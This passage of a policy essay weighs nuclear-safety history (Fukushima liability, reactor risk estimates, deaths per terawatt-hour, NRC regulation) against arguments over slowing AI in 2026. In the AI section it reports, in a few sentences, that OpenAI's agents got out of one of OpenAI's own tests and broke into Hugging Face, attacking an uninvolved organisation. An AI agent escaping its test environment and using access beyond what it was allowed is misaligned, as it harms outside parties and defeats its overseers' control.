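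Liability without fault gives a company a reason to take even a disputed warning seriously, since it will have to pay for the damage if the warning proves right. This incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what the company is worth. JapanIR's *Tokyo Electric Power Company Holdings, Incorporated* (2026) estimates compensation at 13.67 trillion yen, more than ten times TEPCO's market value in April 2026, and the government has had to advance the money.

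### How probable is probable enough?

The courts disagreed partly because they were considering different precautions. The lawyers prosecuting the executives had to argue that TEPCO should have shut the plant down until it had a sea wall, since they did not claim that the company could have finished one before March 2011. The appeal judges reasoned that a shutdown is a drastic step for a company legally required to supply electricity, so the danger must be correspondingly clear before the law requires one. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning. Maeda (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, considers the decision natural under Japanese negligence law, in which the care required depends partly on the value of the activity.

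In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the same idea as a formula, under which a person is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. This is the inequality p × r × H > C, and we can put rough numbers into it for Fukushima.

A 20% chance in 30 years is about 1 in 135 a year for the whole trench. If one earthquake breaks about a quarter of the trench, the chance off Fukushima is roughly 1 in 500 a year. But the 15.7-metre figure was close to a worst case, and the seismologists might have been wrong. If there was only one chance in five that the danger was real and severe enough to cause a meltdown, the annual probability of a meltdown was about 1 in 2,500.

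One measure of the loss is the 13.3 trillion yen that the district court awarded, a total given in *News Watch*, which is published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. The award covered 1.6 trillion for decommissioning, 4.6 trillion for decontamination and related measures, and the rest for compensation to victims. If a sea wall cost 50 billion yen, halved the yearly risk of 1 in 2,500 and protected the plant for 20 years, its expected benefit would be 1/2,500 × 20 × 0.5 × 13,300 billion, or about 53 billion yen. The wall would be just worth building, although interest on the money could reverse that result.

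The same method gives a break-even probability for other precautions. The costs and the shares of risk removed are assumptions.

| Precaution | Assumed cost | Risk removed | Worthwhile if the annual probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watertight doors and a generator uphill | 2 billion yen | One third | 1 in 44,000 |
| Sea wall | 50 billion yen | Half | 1 in 2,700 |
| Shutting the plant | 200 billion yen a year | All | 1 in 67 |

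On these figures, a warning of a 1 in 2,500 chance clearly justified the doors and the generator but fell far short of justifying a shutdown. Even someone who fully trusted the long-term assessment and put the chance at 1 in 500 would not have closed the plant. The acquittals are therefore compatible with the view that TEPCO was wrong to do nothing. The 2025 shareholder ruling is harder to reconcile with the case for the cheaper measures, though judges may reasonably want firmer proof before making four people personally liable for trillions of yen.

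The calculation leaves out financial losses caused by fear, lives lost, and what Japan lost by later closing its other reactors, which also led to deaths. It also assesses the wall as a decision made in 2008, not as a way to prevent the 2011 accident. In a separate opinion to the 2025 decision, Justice Koichi Kusano thought it inconceivable that TEPCO could have finished protective works in time. The doors and the generator would have been quicker to install, but it is uncertain whether they would have withstood 5.5 metres of water.

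Kusano thought TEPCO's most urgent responsibility was a cheaper one, to report the 15.7-metre estimate to the government promptly. TEPCO waited two years and ten months. If it had reported promptly, the minister could have ordered it to protect the plant. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not have restarted until TEPCO complied with the order, so all four might have been shut down when the tsunami came. Kusano acknowledged that the minister might not have issued the order.

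Reporting would have cost TEPCO almost nothing directly, so by Hand's formula even a very doubtful estimate was worth passing on. It would also have moved the decision about a shutdown from executives who would lose revenue to a minister who could weigh the whole country's interests. Chan and colleagues want legislation under which AI companies would report on their automated research. This has the same attraction, because nobody has to agree first on how probable the danger is.

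A duty to report hazards still leaves companies free not to look for them. The Sendai High Court found in 2020 that the state and TEPCO had so feared the expense of protection that they tried to avoid calculating the tsunami's possible height at all. Foreseeability is a weak standard in such cases, because a manager who never orders the calculation can later say he had no warning. The 2006 order to recheck every plant was more effective because it required TEPCO to calculate how high the water could come, and the company had a result within two years.

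## The record in numbers and what caution cost

Engineers could only guess the annual probability of a large tsunami at Fukushima, and the case for building a sea wall depended on it. Since 1972, engineers have also tried to calculate how likely a whole reactor is to have an accident in a given year, and the world's reactors have now run long enough to check those calculations against real accidents. Opponents of precaution get their best evidence from comparing nuclear power's record with that of the fuels that replaced it.

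### Calculating a meltdown that had not happened

For the 1957 study that preceded the Price-Anderson Act, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts, who put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC admitted that nobody "will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1972 the AEC nevertheless began a study to calculate it, directed by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sixty people worked on the study for three years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400).

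Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. The analyst adds the probabilities of several unlikely faults if any one of them would cause the failure, and multiplies them if they all have to happen together.

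Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and that either of two pumps can replace the lost water. Each pump has a 1 in 200 chance of motor failure and a 1 in 200 chance that somebody has left its valve shut, so it fails about 1 time in 100. Both pumps then fail 1 time in 10,000, and a pipe break causes a meltdown once in 10 million reactor-years.

The multiplication is valid only if the two pumps fail independently. The same crew might service both valves and, when it leaves the first shut, also leave the second shut one time in ten. Both pumps would then be useless at least 1 time in 2,000, and the meltdown would be five times as likely. Analysts call the loss of both pumps to one cause a common-cause failure. At Three Mile Island both emergency feedwater valves were shut, and at Fukushima one tsunami disabled the emergency power of four reactors.

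Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the hundred reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980. The team expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant. It put the chance that an accident at any of the hundred reactors would quickly kill 1,000 people at 1 in a million per year, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would.

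That comparison, in the executive summary, counted only deaths soon after an accident, because the team had no matching figures on delayed deaths from other disasters. The same summary predicted that a nuclear accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades, or about 5,000 over thirty years. The charts that made reactors look safer than dams and aeroplanes included none of these cancers.

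### The Lewis review

The summary worried Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended using it more. They could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study team had greatly understated the uncertainty by putting it at about a factor of five either way.

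Several weaknesses made, or may have made, the estimate too optimistic. The team had little data on rare failures, treated common-cause failures inadequately and used some statistical methods that were wrong. Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed.

Other choices made it too pessimistic. Most importantly, the team did not account for operators' ability to improvise. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while checking for air leaks with a candle. The fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling, but its operators kept the core covered with water by using a pump intended for another purpose.

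Rasmussen's team conceded that it could not prove it had thought of every way an accident could happen. The panel said that completeness in the mathematical sense was impossible. One member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, wrote in a footnote that he doubted the method could give high confidence in a probability well below the limit set by experience.

His doubt can be put into numbers. If an event has a constant yearly chance and has not happened in n years, statisticians can rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances above about 3/n. American commercial reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which ruled out only a yearly chance per reactor above about 1 in 67. Rasmussen's figure was 300 times lower, and only the diagrams supported the difference. In a transcript of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, the television interviewer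 Robert MacNeil asked whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure whether they were, and Lewis answered "That's exactly right".

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall estimate reliable, in a statement that Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress. The NRC also told its staff to keep using the method, chiefly to compare risks. The NRC now says in its own history that the summary's assurance "belied its underlying uncertainty".

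The Three Mile Island accident came ten weeks after that statement and in some ways vindicated the study. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect the study's findings about small leaks and human error. Rasmussen's team had also predicted that a typical meltdown would cause less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. That figure excluded damage to the plant itself, and Three Mile Island's owners lost more than $1 billion.

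The industry's side thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended earlier reviews for the utilities' research institute, concluded that the study's estimate was most likely 12 times too high and at most 4 times too low. American experience since then is closer to the second figure, with one core melted in nearly 5,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of even one meltdown in that time would be about 5%.

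### Predicted and counted

In 1986, after four years of consultation and trial, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted formal safety goals. Under these goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of accidental death or of fatal cancer. Because nobody can measure such a small addition, the commission's staff proposed two simpler tests for judging changes to a plant: core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radioactive material no more than once in 100,000 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1997). An advisory committee wanted to make the core damage limit a fundamental goal, but the commission refused in 2000.

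These figures can be checked against about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, though the result depends on what one counts. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, reports 415 reactors in operation with an average age of about 32 years, or some 13,000 reactor-years. Most of the rest comes from about 200 closed reactors, which ran for just under 30 years on average.

| What counts as an event | Number | One per |
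|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, including small partial melts in four early reactors | 9 | 2,200 reactor-years |
| Melted cores at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 4,000 reactor-years |
| Accidents at those three plants | 3 | 6,700 reactor-years |
| Accidents with a large release | 2 | 10,000 reactor-years |

The first row adds Fermi 1 in Michigan, Lucens in Switzerland and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France. People who leave them out say that only a little fuel melted, or that the reactors were experimental. It makes sense to count Fukushima once when estimating how often accidents start, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, and three times when estimating how likely a given reactor is to melt.

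Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are consistent with the American target of one per 10,000. At that rate, the expected number is two, and three or more would occur by chance about a third of the time. It is harder to argue that reactors have met the target for large releases, which is one per 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number is 0.2, and the chance of two or more is under 2%, although Fukushima's release was arguably not early enough to count.

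Defenders of American plants fairly object that the NRC never licensed a reactor like Chernobyl's, and that most of the reactors that failed were designed before the targets existed. But excluding every accident whose cause engineers have since corrected would give any technology a perfect record. The absence of meltdowns since 2011 doesn't establish that the rate has fallen. Reactors have run for about 6,000 reactor-years since then, and if the rate were still one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, there would be a 22% chance of seeing none. About half of the 417 operating reactors in the IAEA (2026) age table have run for at least 40 years, so experience also provides little evidence about new designs.

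### Can anyone know in advance?

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that nobody can show a machine is extremely reliable until it has been in service for a very long time. Reliability calculations depend on judgements about which failures matter and whether they are independent, and tests cannot run long enough to check those judgements. A serious accident can therefore happen even when the engineers have reasoned well.

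Downer accepts that airliners are extraordinarily reliable and attributes this to their history. Thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, manufacturers change designs slowly, and investigators have learned from a long series of crashes. But reactors are few and varied, and no society would tolerate enough meltdowns for engineers to learn as much.

A hundred reactors would have to run for 300 years without a meltdown to show, with 95% confidence, that the meltdown rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Designers of some newer reactors claim a rate below one in a million. To confirm that with the same confidence, all of today's reactors would have to run for about 7,000 years without a meltdown.

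The calculations can still be useful. In *Nuclear's Dark Period*, Austin Vernon, an engineer who blogs about energy, describes how fault trees changed the way utilities ran their plants. Staff had concentrated on equipment that regulators classed as safety-related, and discovered that many ordinary components also protected the core. They also learned which parts they could safely take out of service together. Such findings depend on one risk being larger than another, so they can hold even if the estimates of both are wrong. However, the method cannot reveal a risk that the analyst left out, and its estimate of a risk that he included can be wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that the assessments assumed fewer mistakes by workers than plants had experienced.

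### Deaths per unit of electricity

The case against precaution depends only on the claim that reactors, accidents included, kill fewer people than their main competitor. This can be true without a very low accident rate, and the evidence for it is strong.

Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *Electricity generation and health* (2007) that coal in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, nearly all through air pollution. That estimate is uncertain by a factor of four either way. Their figure for gas was 2.8. A large reactor generates a terawatt-hour in six or seven weeks.

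Chernobyl is the largest uncertainty in nuclear power's death toll. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. Estimates of the later cancers depend mainly on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. In this model, one millisievert, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year, adds about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer. That is trivial for one person, but if ten million people receive it, the model predicts 500 deaths. So the estimated total grows as researchers include people further away who received smaller doses.

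In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, predicted up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. *Estimates of the Cancer Burden in Europe from Radioactive Fallout from the Chernobyl Accident* (Cardis et al., 2006) covered all of Europe and predicted about 16,000 deaths by 2065. A report for the Green group in the European Parliament predicted 30,000 to 60,000.

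Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours of electricity. Each nuclear row below combines an estimate of deaths from Chernobyl with the about 2,300 deaths that Japanese authorities link to the evacuation of Fukushima and its aftermath. The rows leave out routine deaths in mining and construction, which would add a few hundredths of a death per terawatt-hour.

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
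|---|---|
| Coal | 25 (range 6 to 98) |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Nuclear, 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.6 |
| Nuclear, 16,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.2 |
| Nuclear, 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.06 |

Even the highest of these nuclear figures is a tenth of the lowest coal figure. Rejecting the linear model would lower the estimate of deaths from Chernobyl, but the coal estimates are also based on the assumption that harm rises in proportion to exposure, down to low levels of pollution. Anyone who accepts that assumption for soot but rejects it for radiation needs a reason for the difference.

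### Lives lost to caution

Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, climate scientists then at NASA and Columbia University, used such rates in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013). They estimated that between 1971 and 2009 nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths that power plants, mostly coal-fired, would otherwise have caused. Their estimate depends on the death rate for coal, which is very uncertain, and on what utilities would have built instead, which nobody knows exactly. But coal was the most likely substitute in the 1970s, and even a quarter of their estimate would mean more than 400,000 lives saved. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* estimates that nuclear power has also avoided 97.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide compared with coal, more than two years of emissions from the world's energy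 sector.

Evidence from shutdowns is more direct because researchers can compare outcomes before and after. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied Japan in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). After Fukushima, utilities closed their other reactors and burned imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. People used less heating, and more of them died in cold weather. The economists estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in large cities that held a little over a quarter of Japan's population.

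"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production after the Fukushima accident had killed more people than the accident itself. Radiation from the accident has killed few people, if any, so the comparison depends on how many of the evacuation deaths are attributed to the accident. Critics of precaution can attribute some of them to precaution instead, because the authorities moved frail patients out of hospitals to spare them doses that would have done most of them little harm. But the authorities faced that choice only because of the meltdowns.

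Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations to work out what replaced the electricity lost in the first closures, and found that it was mainly coal power and imports. In an early version of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, they estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The 2022 version puts the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths. They think policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of accidents to consider the closures worthwhile.

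Both cases concern working reactors that closed quickly. The result would be different in a country that replaced its reactors with wind and solar power, which kill about as few people per unit of energy as nuclear power does. These studies are strong evidence against closing working reactors while coal plants still run, but weaker evidence against inspecting reactors or requiring better pumps.

Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" applies Kharecha and Hansen's reasoning to AI. He writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. But Kharecha and Hansen were counting the effects of electricity that reactors had already generated, whereas Andreessen has to predict what future systems will cure.

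### Why America stopped building

In 1973 the AEC forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes the shortfall to a regulatory ratchet, in which the NRC added requirements until new plants were uneconomic.

American orders for new reactors collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although fear after the accident is popularly blamed for killing the industry. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had slowed after the oil crisis, and interest rates had risen. Vernon adds that in the early 1980s the government deregulated gas and the railways that carried coal, which made both fuels cheaper. Existing reactors also reduced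 demand for new ones. They ran at less than 60% of capacity in the early 1980s and now run at more than 90%, which gave utilities the output of one extra plant for every two they owned.

Regulation before 1979 could still have caused much of the rise in costs, since the disputes of the early 1970s brought stricter rules, redesigns and delays to plants already under construction. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, broke the costs down by component. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the increase came from "soft" costs such as supervising labour. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation was therefore not the sole cause, but it contributed to the soft costs too, because some of the supervision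 existed to satisfy inspectors.

The two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were supposed to cost about $14 billion but ended up costing around $35 billion, and their design suggests another cause. Pumps cool the core in normal operation, but the emergency cooling relies on natural circulation, so a small change to a pipe during construction can require recalculating the flow. Vernon says builders of this design needed more detailed drawings than the NRC required for a licence. He also reports that only about 12% of the retrofit costs at existing plants came from changes specific to Three Mile Island.

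Supporters of regulation also reply that the accidents harmed the industry more than precautions would have. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and that countries were more than 90% less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl. CNAS urges the US government to act before a comparable AI disaster, which could destroy public trust and stall innovation. It also opposes heavy rules based on speculative fears.

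This reply conflicts with the previous one. If American orders had already collapsed for economic reasons, Three Mile Island cannot have caused most of the American decline, and part of the 72% must reflect earlier trends. The accidents are a better explanation elsewhere, since Germany and Japan closed working reactors within months of Fukushima. The damage to the industry also fades, as PBS NewsHour's *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (2026) reports about 70 reactors under construction forty years after Chernobyl.

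### Radiation rules and the 2025 order

Critics of nuclear regulation object most strongly to ALARA, the principle that plants must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. It follows from the linear model, in which every dose carries some risk and so every reduction has some value. Jack Devanney, the nuclear blogger, argues that this gives regulators no reason to stop requiring more protection. In his view, whenever reactors become cheaper than coal, a plant can "reasonably" afford more protection, which uses up the saving.

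Guerra and Khlaaf, safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, reply that this misreads the principle, because "reasonably" means that a plant must weigh cost and need not make unjustifiably expensive reductions. They accept that some regulators and companies may minimise doses regardless of cost, but they want to correct that practice and keep the principle. Vernon doubts that abolishing ALARA would save much, because well-run plants would protect their workers anyway. In one of his examples, regulators banned a hard cobalt alloy from valves because neutrons make cobalt radioactive. The substitutes wore out sooner, and calculations showed that in some cases the extra maintenance exposed workers to more radiation than the cheaper alloy valves would have.

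South Korea's experience also counts against Devanney's explanation. The country follows the same international radiation guidance, but Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that its construction costs had fallen. The principle therefore does not make reactors expensive by itself, though American regulators may have applied it in a more costly way.

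In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules by November 2026 and to decide on any new reactor within 18 months of an application. The order describes the linear model and ALARA as unscientific, and requires the NRC to consult the departments of defence and energy about radiation limits. The Department of Energy then opened a pilot programme that lets companies build test reactors with its approval and without an NRC licence. In October 2025 the two agencies agreed that when the NRC later reviews a design the department has approved, it will concentrate on new risks.

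Guerra and Khlaaf object that the order offers no tested replacement for the linear model. The international bodies that review the evidence have repeatedly kept the model because the data on low doses are too weak to establish a safe threshold. Guerra and Khlaaf also object that the order weakens the NRC's independence, which a February 2025 order had already reduced by giving the White House budget office oversight of the agency's rules. They attribute the haste to AI companies' demand for electricity, and think the nuclear industry owes its remarkable safety record to the practices that the later order puts at risk.

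Their last point is the strongest reply to the claim that the low death rate proves regulation was unnecessary. That rate comes from reactors with containments, backup cooling and resident inspectors, and nobody has run a large fleet without them. But this does not show that every rule contributed to the low rate. An 18-month deadline might remove idle time or it might remove analysis, depending on the NRC's staff and how unfamiliar the design is. The analysis matters most for a new type of reactor, which has no operating record.

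### When caution pays

Precaution is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents, p × r × H, exceeds its cost, C. There is now enough experience with reactors to estimate each term roughly.

If a government closes an average reactor and burns coal instead, the coal must replace about 6.5 terawatt-hours a year. At 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, it kills about 160 people a year. If a large release happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, it would have to kill 1.6 million people for the closure to prevent as many deaths as the coal causes. If gas replaces the reactor, the figure is about 180,000, still three times the highest estimate above for Chernobyl. The loss is bounded in the sense that no plausible reactor accident is that deadly. The critics of closure are therefore right, even under very pessimistic assumptions.

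The same bound limits how much is worth spending on safety. Suppose a large release costs $200 billion, about twice what the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO's executives to pay. Removing the whole risk from one reactor for 60 years would then be worth 1/10,000 × 60 × $200 billion, or $1.2 billion. A $100 million system that halved the risk would return six times its cost. Rules that added $5 billion to the cost of a plant would cost more than the reduction in risk could be worth.

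But p in this calculation comes from reactors that already had the precautions. If reactors without them would have a large release once in 1,000 reactor-years, the precautions prevent nine in ten such releases and are worth nearly $11 billion per plant. Using today's accident rate to value the rules that helped produce it therefore understates their value. The calculation is more reliable for an additional rule than for all the existing rules together.

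AI differs first in the size of the loss. Suppose a government delays frontier AI by one year. About 60 million people die each year, and without the delay AI might eventually have saved some of them. The table shows how much the delay would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe to be justified, counting only deaths.

| Deaths in the worst case | If AI would save 1% of a year's deaths | If AI would save half of them |
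|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Never justified | Never justified |
| 10 million | 6 percentage points | Never justified |
| Everyone alive | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 270 |

The top row applies for people who expect AI accidents to resemble industrial ones, and there a general delay cannot be worthwhile. The bottom row applies for those who think AI could kill everyone, and there a small reduction in risk is enough. The writer Scott Alexander, whom AI Impacts quotes, put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. If he is right, a delay would need to remove only a fiftieth of that risk to meet the highest threshold in the bottom row. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, even a delay that removed all of the risk would miss that threshold, and a delay would have to remove at least three-quarters of the risk to meet the lower one.

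The benefits lost are just as disputed. Alexander also gave more than a 50% chance that within a century a world without AI would be dead or in severe decline. AI Impacts considers this far too pessimistic. It cites nuclear power as a technology that regulation stopped while the rest of society carried on, and judges the loss bearable because growth continued. The example is less reassuring once deaths are counted, because a society can bear a large loss without noticing it. Reactors supplied about 1,360 terawatt-hours less in 2000 than the 1973 forecast. If coal had filled the whole gap, at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, it would have caused some 34,000 deaths a year. This is an upper limit, since gas filled part of the gap and the forecast was probably unrealistic.

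Alexander thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without much risk of decline, and he did not conclude that AI should go ahead unchecked. Such pauses would also sacrifice much less than a permanent ban, though a critic can still doubt that they would work. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) uses the law that put a man with a flag in front of each car as a warning to AI regulators. If rules copied from the nuclear industry suited AI as badly, r would be close to zero, however large H is.

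Accident counts cannot yet settle the argument over p. Four years without a catastrophe would exclude only an annual chance of catastrophe above about one in two, by the same rule that limited Rasmussen's claims. Even that assumes each year's systems are no more dangerous than the previous year's.

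## AI in 2026: who warns, who disputes and what the incidents show

AI's record is too short for anyone to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe from accident counts, so people rely on specialists' opinions and near misses, both of which were plentiful in 2026. The specialists disagree with one another, and some of the most alarming statements come from the people who run AI companies. Advocates of caution often describe the danger as obvious to specialists and disputed by industry, which is roughly true of the 1972 dispute over emergency reactor cooling but a poor description of AI.

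### Warnings from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all 1,134 people who signed that day worked at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

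In an open letter, employees of the biggest AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. An engineer who thought AI was moving at the right speed in July could have signed, so the headline of 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) goes further than the letter did. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that at some point AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The blogger Zvi reproduces the company's statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

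Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed too, and by September he thought that point had come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not want training to stop. He had seen little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous ones from them.

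Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release limits misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the July breach, in which the agents got out of one of OpenAI's own tests.

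The best-known warnings from outside the companies come from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work on neural networks made today's systems possible. Neither man is selling AI, so neither needs to make it look powerful for that purpose. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers, and has put the chance of AI taking control from people at 10 to 20%. Bengio has led an international scientific review of AI safety.

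### What the sceptics dispute

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but thinks they are wrong. He thinks language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, and that making them bigger will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has compared regulating superhuman AI now to regulating transatlantic jets in 1925. Engineers made airliners safe by building and improving them, and he expects AI to become safe the same way.

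That comparison is a good argument against detailed rules for machines that nobody can yet describe. It is weaker against rules for the systems of 2026, which already act on computer networks and, while being tested, have attacked companies that were not involved in the test.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models but still wants existing AI systems regulated. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause and told the Senate that the United States needed an agency for AI. His position is consistent, because an unreliable system in wide use can do harm without being very intelligent.

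Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a more thorough alternative in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They argue that even if AI methods improve quickly, organisations will take decades to change how they work, which leaves time to adapt. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit damage regardless of who or what causes it, to restrictions on who may build AI. They also argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Frank von Hippel made a similar complaint about meltdown probabilities in 1978.

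The Hugging Face breach supports both sides. The agents attacked an organisation that had not adopted them. But resilience worked as it should, in that the damage was small and Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days.

The Trump administration objected that slowing down could mean losing the AI race, an objection that did not depend on AI being safe. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the president answered Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, and each government's refusal gave the other a reason to refuse.

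In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, at 5 or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 38 and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. About 15% of the people invited took part, so the sample may not represent the field.

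A forecasting tournament in 2022 compared AI specialists with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. After months of exchanging arguments, which changed few minds, the median specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both surveys are older than the systems of 2026, so they are evidence that informed people disagree widely but may not reflect what those people believe now.

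This disagreement matters less for policy than it seems to, because the case for delay depends at least as much on how many deaths AI would prevent. If AI would save half the people who die each year, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by at least 1 in 270. The delay would have to remove 97% of the risk on the superforecasters' figure, but only 12% on the specialists'. If AI would save only 1% of the people who die each year, a delay that removes 2% of the risk is worthwhile even on the superforecasters' figure.

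An AI researcher who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe also resembles the Oak Ridge specialists of 1972, who doubted emergency cooling without predicting that it would fail. Kraus comes close to this position. He thinks it is too early for either side to claim it has been proved right, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### Why would a company warn about its own product?

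Reactor manufacturers defended their products. Leading AI developers say that their own technology could get out of control, and they go on building it.

Some critics suspect a commercial motive, because a company that warns its product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Quartz described a warning that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly a "positioning statement", and one reading of his September essay was that it advertised Anthropic before its shares went on sale. The company raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Other critics think the companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a small AI video company, said that incumbents would write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's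 *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Amodei was already working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, so a share sale cannot explain why he holds his views, though it might explain when he publishes them. His proposals don't reveal his motive either, because a frightened developer and one protecting its lead would both want limits on every company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in its title. A company that slows down alone loses ground, even if every company would rather slow down together.

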